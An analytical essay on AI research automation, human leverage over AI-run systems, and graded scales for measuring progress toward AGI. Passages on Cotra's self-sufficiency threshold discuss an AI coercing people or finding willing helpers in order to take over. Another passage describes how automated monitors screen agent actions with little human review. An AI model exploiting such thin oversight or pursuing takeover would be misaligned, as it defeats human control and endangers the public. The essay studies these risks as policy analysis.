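Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when AI carries out a research project mostly on its own. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

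The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, then ruled them out using tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed course. They asked for AI reviews of their drafts dozens of times. None recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

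Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worked on the experiment, had also argued publicly that AI's effects will be gradual. But repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and the team published its materials so that others could judge. Both companies have since released stronger models. The result is good evidence that mid-2026 agents weren't ready to do this kind of research alone, but that may soon change.

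Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI may not need much originality to automate its own development. He argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI has advanced mostly because people scale systems up, see what breaks and fix it. He cites Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. If those were shares of working time, AI that did the perspiration 50 times as fast would make research 34 times as fast without contributing any original ideas.

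The two rejected papers suggest the split isn't so neat. The agents started with reasonable ideas but lacked the judgement to tell when evidence was too weak and when to abandon an approach. Researchers need that judgement throughout a project. Clark says it isn't yet clear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. Even so, he puts the chance at more than 60% that, by the end of 2028, AI could build its own successor without human involvement.

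### From the laboratory to other work

Narayanan argues that even if a laboratory completely automated its research, this wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work. In his talk, he separates four things that people often assume will arrive together: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks none of them implies any of the others. An AI could improve its own speed and efficiency, which a computer can easily measure, without becoming more creative. Even a brilliant idea for a cancer drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

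He also notes that machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. One reason is that people want more translation when it is cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the link between research and the economy. Their feedback loop requires only that AI gets better at improving algorithms, so it could run for some time while AI makes little progress at work where success is harder to check.

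These arguments are much stronger for the first few years after such a breakthrough than for the long run. Translators have kept their jobs while they could still add something, which doesn't show what would happen if removing them improved the translations. Narayanan hopes that people using AI will keep outperforming AI alone. In chess they no longer do, though he would say that few jobs are like chess. He also accepts that a future break with past trends, perhaps from AI improving itself, could make his framework a poor guide.

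### Who can refuse

A government that wants to jail its critics needs police to arrest them, clerks to process them and guards to hold them. If enough of those people refuse, the plan fails. Companies depend on their staff in much the same way. If machines did all the work, people could no longer stop a government or company by refusing to do it.

But people may lose that power well before they stop being useful. Suppose an industry could keep producing 40% of its normal output without any staff. Its workers would still be very useful, since output would fall by 60% if they left. Before adequacy, a strike would have stopped production. Now an owner who cares more about control than output can dismiss the strikers and accept the loss. Human leverage therefore starts to weaken at adequacy, and much of it could be gone long before supremacy.

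Leverage also depends on how many people an institution needs and how easily it can replace them. Ten thousand specialists have more power than ten thousand people doing what an AI tells them through an earpiece. A ruler could also weaken officials' leverage without replacing them, by using AI to identify who is likely to disobey.

#### AI that needs nobody

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is the extreme case. Planned Obsolescence points out that AI systems that still needed people would destroy themselves by killing everyone. To survive without people, they would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build more data centres. Eventually they would also need new science to overcome shortages and cope with environmental damage, including damage from their own industry.

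The threshold depends on how AI has been deployed as well as on what it can do. If AI could run a power grid but people still did all the maintenance, it might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid once people were gone. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, and thinks anyone who expects longer delays has a real disagreement with her about the future.

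Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees with Cotra about how soon AI will be self-sufficient. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she considers it more likely than not within ten years, while he gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small robots delivered lunches along pavements. They seemed to work so well that he wrote they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. For humanoid robots, he worries about hands that can't match a human hand, and above all about repairs, because a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week can't replace a worker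 who can work for thirty years.

Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and AI is improving those brains quickly. She also suggests tracking production figures. If companies built 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 5 million after nine years and more than 100 million after fourteen. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, whereas Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. So they could agree on the growth rate and still differ by five years or more on when there would be enough robots. The calculation ignores robots that break, which is Lee's biggest worry.

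Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines every semiconductor worker disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable. She also thinks AI could learn much of it by trial and error, doing the work badly at first. Lee isn't sure replacing the workers would be so profitable, since he suspects the routine tasks in these factories are already automated.

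Lee is more convincing about robots, because Cotra's ten years leaves very little room for delays. But Cotra also allows for another route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny biological machines and hardly needs robots. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is.

He concedes, though, that AI might be able to run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, by making the decisions and directing people who wore cameras and earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this. The AI would still need human bodies, so people would have leverage, but only if enough of them could organise a refusal. Anyone waiting for complete self-sufficiency would miss this change.

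Cotra agrees that weaker milestones will probably be more useful for policy. She wants researchers to track how many people could die without affecting AI systems' survival. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. If the number needed fell to a few thousand, an AI that wanted to take over could coerce them or find enough willing helpers. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low while robots still need help, because many tasks are geographically spread out and need people on site, as a mine in Chile does.

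#### Too early, or too late to notice

AI could also take over while it still depended on people for physical work, as Cotra acknowledges. MacAskill and Moorhouse list other dangers that could arise while people are still useful, including new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that rely on AI. They argue that some of these will arrive before superintelligent AI is available to help deal with them. A small group that used AI to seize power would be dangerous however much its members contributed.

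Even people watching for the loss of human leverage might not notice it, because nobody tests for it by removing all the staff from a working power grid. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody knows whether the few remaining humans are essential. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by recording which steps in making chips and generating power still need people. Companies could also leave a low-risk project entirely to AI for several months, which would be a longer version of the experiment with the two NeurIPS questions.

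### People as the source of goals and approval

People might remain useful even if AI did all the work better, because somebody has to decide what the work is for. Narayanan compares the change to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines, when crews stopped supplying the power and concentrated on steering. He opposes automating peer review because he thinks it would give AI control over the direction of science.

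Setting goals needn't take much time, so it might hardly slow anything down. Approval can take longer, because people have to understand what they are approving. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if technology advanced ten times faster, it would be as if people who hadn't sped up were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A person with that little time would either delay the work or approve things without checking them properly.

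Anthropic already leaves most of the checking of its AI agents to software. It reports that about 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time, and that an automated monitor examines every action before it happens. Another automated system reviews their actions afterwards. About 100,000 transcripts a week get flagged for further review, and people see roughly 50 of them, according to Raj. This may well be sensible, since nobody could read them all, but it means human approval depends heavily on which cases the software selects.

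The arguments from speed and power also differ on the value of human approval. A manager who spends a day checking an AI's plan is a bottleneck under the argument from speed, but under the argument from power she is valuable because she can refuse, even if she does so only once in ten years. A company that judged her only by output would remove her once her mistakes and delays cost it more money than she saved. If she was the last person whose approval the system needed, removing her would leave nobody inside the company who could stop it by refusing.

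## Graded scales of generality and how they are scored

AI could take years to go from beating people at a few tasks to making them unnecessary at all tasks. A graded scale measures progress between these two points. Building one requires choosing which tasks to test, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the results into a level or score. These choices differ among the main scales, so the same system can rate highly on one and poorly on another.

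### Levels based on percentiles

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, sort systems by generality and performance. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are the performance levels, with examples from 2023:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
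|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through a website |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
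| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

A narrow system only has to reach the standard on its own task. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, so it counts as superhuman even though it does nothing else. A general system has to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better or worse on the rest.

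The levels show how far apart existing definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which the chatbots of 2023 already met, at the Emerging level. They place the computer scientist Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Competent. They think the definition in OpenAI's charter best fits Exceptional, three levels above Emerging, so people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be using very different definitions.

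There is not yet a set procedure for working out a general system's level, because there is no agreed list of tasks to test. Morris and colleagues chose not to write one because they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to help, and they expected testers to keep adding tasks. They said the list should cover learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people are thinking. Their own ratings are approximate.

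### How many tasks is "most"?

Morris and colleagues also leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass. They write that passing the majority would be enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though not 100%.

The invented system scores at the 99th, 99th, 95th, 92nd, 90th, 80th, 70th, 55th, 40th and 20th percentiles on ten kinds of task. If all ten are cognitive and "most" means more than half, it has to meet a level's standard on six of them to reach that level. It reaches the 50th percentile on eight and the 90th on five, so it is Competent and one task short of Expert. Raising the 80 to 90 would make it Expert, although about 80% of skilled adults would still do better than it on its weakest task.

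If "most" means nine in ten, the system is only Emerging, the level of ChatGPT in 2023, because it is below the median on two tasks and so falls short of Competent. Raising the 80 to 90 would not change its level.

| Tasks on which it must reach the standard | Score that decides the level | Original level | Level after the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 80, later 90 | Competent | Expert |
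| 8 of 10 | 55 | Competent | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | 40 | Emerging | Emerging |
| 10 of 10 | 20 | Emerging | Emerging |

Under each rule, a single score decides the level. A developer who wanted a better rating would work on whichever task was at the cut-off, even if users would gain more from improvements on other tasks.

The level also depends on how testers divide up the work. Suppose they split the system's weakest kind of task into three, and it scores 20 on each. The improved system now reaches the 90th percentile on six of twelve tasks, exactly half, so it drops from Expert back to Competent even though its abilities are the same.

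One remedy would be to make some tasks compulsory, which Morris and colleagues suggest as a possibility but leave undecided. The obvious candidate is learning new skills, which they consider essential to generality because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. If a learning test were compulsory, a system that failed it couldn't compensate by passing many easier tests.

The chatbot ratings date from September 2023 and are badly out of date. Mathematics was then one of the weaknesses that kept the leading models at Emerging, but it is now one of AI's great strengths. Today's best models would surely reach the Competent standard on many more tasks. Whether they reach it on "most" tasks depends on which tasks are counted and what share of them is required, and Morris and colleagues never specified either.

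### Degrees of breadth

The DeepMind scale has several grades of performance but only two of generality. It would class both a Go program and a fully self-driving car as narrow, although driving involves a much wider set of tasks. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing more exactly how general it is. They propose five levels, above a zero for systems that can't do any task:

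- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
- G.4: it works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task.

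In April 2025, they rated AlphaGo G.1 and Waymo's driverless car G.2. They rated both ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) G.3, assessing Claude with access to tools such as a web browser.

These levels separate narrow systems well but are less helpful for chatbots. G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of human cognitive work, so a model can improve greatly without reaching the next level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish the two chatbots on three other scales, which grade how independently a system works, how much it can affect its surroundings, and how complex its goals are. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on each.

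They don't specify how well a system has to do a task to have mastered it. If each of the invented system's ten tasks is a separate domain, the system succeeds in eight by the standard of the median skilled adult and rates G.4. By the standard of the 90th percentile, it succeeds in five, which isn't a majority, and rates G.3. Testers could report both results, since "G.4 at the median and G.3 at the 90th percentile" describes the system better than "Competent" or "G.4" alone.

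### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a percentage score instead of levels. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and a system that meets this standard scores 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it from about a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of their paper, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical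 model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the team left out six physical or sensory ones and formed ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. In reading and writing, for example, recognising letters is worth one point, while reading comprehension, writing and correct usage are worth three each. Testers try the AI on examples of each task and decide how many points it has earned. They can use the best tests available instead of a fixed exam, and they should reword questions in case the developer trained the AI on them. These methods make the score harder to game, but they may also lead two testers to different totals.

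Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores in October 2025:

| Domain, out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
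| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled in two years, but neither model could store new long-term memories. Both also scored zero out of four points for avoiding made-up facts, which Hendrycks and colleagues count under memory retrieval.

The feats that made news in 2026 can't raise the score much. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would gain nothing there. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles under reasoning, where GPT-5 had only three points left to gain. Most of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed were for memory, speed and vision. Limiting the points for each ability is reasonable in a measure of how close AI is to a well-educated adult, but it makes the score a poor guide to superhuman abilities.

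No 2026 model has an official score, so there is no official measure of how many of those points AI has since gained. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, also used the 2025 scores.

#### Does a notebook count as a memory?

Anyone scoring a newer model would have to decide how to treat its workarounds for missing abilities. For example, the memory tests include recalling a grocery list or an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, and a chatbot could pass both by searching its saved conversations.

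Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. They want to know whether AI has the underlying abilities that people have, and argue that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so a notebook that worked well enough would count as memory.

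Ten points are at stake, but testers could partly avoid the dispute by setting harder tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that relying on a model's working memory fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated information. If so, testers could have the AI do an unfamiliar job for a month and see whether it improved as much as a new employee would. If it did, it would have the ability employers care about, whether or not it used a notebook.

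#### What the total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could be misleading. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power.

Adding up points doesn't fit that comparison, because a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. Using the lowest domain score would fit much better, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, hiding two years of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total, which avoids having to choose between these faults.

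The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other choices could be reasonable. Modest changes make little difference:

- McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but the AI score counts them as two. Merging them, and weighting the nine remaining domains equally, would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 61%.
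- Leaving out speed, which depends partly on the chips a model runs on, would raise GPT-5 to 60%.

A larger change can transform the result. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, which covers sensing and moving. If $C$ is a system's average score on four kinds of reasoning and $S$ is its sensorimotor score, its generality is

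$$G = 0.5\,C + 0.5\,S$$

An AI that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50% under the LAPITHS weights. It could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which deliberately leaves out physical skills. The LAPITHS weights might suit someone interested in robots but would not suit someone interested in office work.

Another problem is that the borrowed theory of human intelligence groups abilities by how scores vary among people, and AI abilities can vary quite differently. Anyone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for remembering. Human tests may also miss abilities that nearly everyone has, since psychologists gain little from measuring abilities that hardly differ between people. Morris and colleagues say researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for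 computers before using them.

### Comparing AI with a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues base their standard on a description of a well-educated adult, rather than on test results from a group of such adults. The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, and many graduates would lose points on calculus or musical rhythm.

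*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes testing people and AI on the same tasks. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of speech and other outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once.

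The procedure has three steps:

1. Testers give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, vary the difficulty and format, and have an independent body check the tasks and results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. The sample should be representative of the population, except that everyone has completed at least secondary school.
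3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms. They report the ten percentiles and the uncertainty in each of them as a profile.

These percentiles aren't comparable with those in Levels of AGI, which measures AI only against adults who have the relevant skill. An AI could outperform 90% of a general sample at solving legal problems and still fall short of that paper's Competent level.

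Burnell and colleagues describe an AI above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That holds for each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten at once. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

or about one person in a thousand. In reality, people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would manage it. An AI that only just beat the median everywhere would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people.

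A higher standard would be the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that such an AI could match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty, but they would want further checks because even a representative sample can miss exceptional people. They also considered requiring the AI to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate because the maximum may depend on whether one brilliant person took part.

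#### What belongs to the system

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together. By this standard, a notebook built into a chatbot would count towards the chatbot's memory. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model seems more intelligent with better software around it. The effect can be very large, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

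They leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. They still want testers to measure it, since a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Keeping speed separate seems better than making it a tenth of a total score, which would let a company raise its AI's apparent intelligence by buying faster chips.

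The method is more rigorous than the other scales, but it is still mostly a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so a model might score well only because it had seen the answers. Google DeepMind says it is working with academics on private tests to fill the gaps.

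### Scales for policymakers

Governments need to know what AI can do before planning for its effects on schools and jobs, but few officials have time to interpret dozens of technical tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also runs the PISA school tests, designed its AI Capability Indicators for these officials. Its *From PISA to AI* explains that policymakers had no systematic measure of AI's abilities that was both understandable and relevant to policy.

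Three of the nine indicators cover vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition; and knowledge, learning and memory.

Each indicator has five levels, with the abilities hardest for AI near the top. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 is equivalent to human ability, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. Each level has a short description of what AI at that level can do "accurately and consistently". A group of experts uses test results and its own judgement to decide which description fits the best current systems.

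Experts can account for things that tests miss, such as a robot that works in a demonstration but not in an ordinary kitchen. However, another group of experts might choose a different level, and arranging a new assessment is slow. The OECD spent five years on the indicators, and 32 experts wrote the technical chapters while another 25 reviewed them.

The OECD's ratings lag behind current models. BABL AI's *OECD Releases Framework to Measure AI Capabilities Against Human Skills* reports that the OECD rated the leading systems between levels 2 and 3. But the OECD (2025) finalised those ratings in November 2024, before GPT-5 and every model of 2026. It calls the scales a beta version and intends to refine them. Until it does, an official who relies on the published table will underestimate AI, especially in areas such as mathematical problem solving.

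The levels rank capabilities but don't measure how far apart they are. Moving from level 2 to level 3 might take a year in language and ten in robotics, and in either domain the next step may be a different size. An average of the nine ratings would therefore mean very little. Jaggedness makes even a single rating hard to assign, because an AI might do some of what level 4 describes while failing at something in level 3.

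Separate ratings are useful for labour policy. The OECD (2026) has since compared the indicators with what different occupations require, and found that some occupations are most exposed to AI that handles language and reasoning, while others are more exposed to robots and machine vision. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a new index of the gap between AI's abilities and a job's requirements. Suppose a nursing job needs level 3 in language and level 5 in manipulation, and AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in manipulation. The AI could help with the paperwork long before it could dress a wound. A single score for general intelligence would hide that difference. The OECD cautions that the effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and social choices.

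OpenAI uses a much simpler scale internally. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had described five stages to its staff: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that can take actions, innovators that can help with inventions, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. The stages are easy to remember, but the reported version included no tests or human comparison group. The stages may also arrive out of order. For example, an AI that solved an open problem in mathematics would seem to be an innovator in that field, even if it still made basic mistakes when acting as an agent to book travel.

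### The scales side by side

Aguilera Briones compares Levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' score and the ARC-AGI tests, and concludes that they measure three different quantities. "Emerging" can't be converted into a percentage, or 57% into one of the OECD's levels. A rating is hard to interpret without the name of the scale and the date.

| Scale | What it measures | Human reference group | How it combines results | Latest published rating |
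|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | Performance on cognitive tasks, for narrow and general systems | Adults with the relevant skill | Level reached on "most" tasks, with no share specified | Leading chatbots Emerging, September 2023 |
| Levels of generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Number and variety of domains mastered | No sample | Judgement of which of five descriptions fits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet G.3, April 2025 |
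| AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult, described but not sampled | Adds up to 10 points per domain | GPT-5 57%, October 2025 |
| Cognitive profile, Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Representative sample of adults with secondary education | Separate percentile for each faculty | Hypothetical systems only, March 2026 |
| AI Capability Indicators, OECD | Nine abilities, including physical ones | Human ability in general, as level 5 | Experts choose a level for each ability | Leading systems between levels 2 and 3, November 2024 |
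| OpenAI's five stages | Kind of work that AI can do | None reported | No method reported | OpenAI at stage 1 and close to stage 2, July 2024 |

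## Whether graded scales guide decisions better than a single threshold

The case for graded scales rests on two premises. The first is that AI's abilities improve gradually and at different speeds, so no single date separates weak AI from strong AI. The second is that many decisions about AI are also matters of degree. For example, a company can test a model for a day or a month, and a government can ask for a short report or a full audit. If both premises are right, a scale lets people adjust their response gradually, starting well before AGI, without having to agree on what "AGI" means.

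The premise about abilities has good support. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models released between 2019 and 2025. Their scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and by about 34 a year on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

A high score on a scale that covers many tasks is also much less likely to be a fluke than passing a single threshold. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of the first published book by a computer. Racter, a simple program, met that milestone in 1984 with 120 pages of poems and stories, which interested people mainly because a computer had written them.

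But gradual progress in ability may still have sudden effects. The last tasks that need humans can hold up a whole process, as Amdahl's law shows, so a small improvement in AI that automates those tasks may cause a big jump in output. Morris and colleagues also warn that systems may not move through the levels of their scale at a steady pace, and that a system able to learn new skills might advance much faster.

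Some scales barely move as AI improves. Second Thoughts considered measuring the percentage of open requests on public software projects that AI could handle. That percentage would stay near zero because AI clears the easy requests and leaves the hard ones. Measuring the share of completed requests that AI handled would partly fix this, but it would cover all the available tools together, and only after people had used them.

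### What the driving levels did for policy

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on the driving levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The SAE levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car monitors the road while the feature is on, and the driver takes over when the car signals.

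The levels gave engineers and officials a shared vocabulary. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, introduced them as key concepts in their review of automated vehicles. But the people they consulted strongly wanted a clear line between systems that need a driver's attention and systems that don't, and in January 2022 the commissions recommended writing that line into law.

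The law commissions wanted a single line because criminal responsibility doesn't come in degrees. With a driver-support feature, the person at the wheel is responsible for the driving. Once a feature counts as self-driving, she can look away, and she isn't responsible for what the car does while the feature is on. According to Connected Automated Driving, a European website, the commissions' view is that a technology can't be "a bit" self-driving. They reduced six levels of automation to two yes-or-no questions. The Scottish Law Commission explains that an authority would decide whether each feature met the legal test and whether the car still needed someone on board who could take charge.

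The levels can also mislead, because they mostly describe how the car and the driver divide the work but sound like grades of driving ability. A Level 4 shuttle that only crosses a car park outranks a Level 2 car that can handle most motorways. A driver who hears that her car is partly automated may think she can relax a little, which is dangerous. To avoid such confusion, the commissions wanted to reserve terms like "self-driving" for vehicles that had passed the authorisation process.

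People have similar trouble with AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* cites research by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

The analogy is loose because the driving levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work, whereas the main levels of Morris and colleagues describe how well a system performs compared with people. The history of the driving levels is good evidence that a scale helps people discuss a technology, but also evidence that lawmakers will still want a single threshold.

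### Human level comes back in

A percentile scale includes a human-level threshold. The Competent level begins at the median skilled adult, which is one version of human level, and Morris and colleagues single it out as the level that may bring rapid social change. An official who believed them would watch mainly for that level, and would still have to decide which people and which tasks to use for the comparison.

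In their defence, they expect different risks at different levels. Job losses would become a large risk at the Expert level, and the most extreme dangers would appear mainly at the Exceptional level and above. If they are right, Competent is only one of several important points. But they still chose round numbers for the boundaries, and they give no evidence that anything in particular happens when AI passes the 90th percentile rather than the 85th.

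A scale can measure AI against people without treating human level as a threshold. Second Thoughts suggests asking how long a software project AI can complete by itself, counted in the hours a skilled programmer would need. Human working time is then only the unit, and neither eight hours nor eighty has to be a threshold. The drawback is the human time needed to set up the test, since timing a person on a one-month project takes a month of their work.

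Scales may also change what people dispute about AGI without ending the disputes. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) favours graded responses, such as shared transparency standards for commercial AI and verification for strategic systems, but predicts that the main geopolitical struggle will be over which category each development belongs in. Any level with large consequences would cause similar disputes. The companies with the most at stake may also have written the levels, as Google DeepMind did. Aguilera Briones compares that to a firm writing the safety standard for its own products.

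One remedy is to make the consequences gradual too. A family that loses an entire benefit by earning £1 too much has a strong reason to dispute that pound. It would have less reason to do so under an income tax that takes slightly more of each extra pound. A rule for AI could work like the tax, for example by requiring more hours of testing as a model's score rises. This only works for requirements that can vary in amount.

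### The same level with different dangers

Suppose two models both average the 60th percentile across ten skills. One scores at the 60th percentile on every skill, while the other scores at the 99th for breaking into computers and at about the 56th on the other nine. Both count as Competent, but the second is a much greater threat to a hospital's network.

Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a general test of AI. They call this controversial, because malicious people could use a public test to train their own systems. Including those abilities also wouldn't help much if evaluators then reported only an overall level.

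Danger depends, too, on what people let a system do. Morris and colleagues therefore set out a separate scale of autonomy, with the kind of system likely to make each level practical and the risks it could introduce:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Likely to need | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | No AI | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and AI does routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
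| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided relationships with AI, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5. Agent | AI works by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | AI with the wrong goals, concentration of power |

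People choose how much autonomy to give an AI system. A hospital might use a very capable system only to answer doctors' questions, while a hobbyist lets a much weaker one send emails and spend money unsupervised. The hobbyist's system could easily do more harm. Some risks even fall as performance rises. For example, Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes than systems at lower levels.

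"Levels of AGI" predicted how much autonomy would accompany each level of performance, but companies can give systems more autonomy before they reach the predicted level. The agents Anthropic runs under mostly automated checks aren't fully autonomous, because staff still direct them, but they have a lot of freedom for systems that nobody has officially rated above Emerging. A regulator who wants to know how much autonomy AI has should measure it directly rather than infer it from a performance level.

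### Do AI abilities share a general factor?

A single score is more informative if abilities are correlated. People's abilities are somewhat correlated, and Krakauer notes that one statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. If AI has a similar general factor, a model's overall score should predict much of what it can do.

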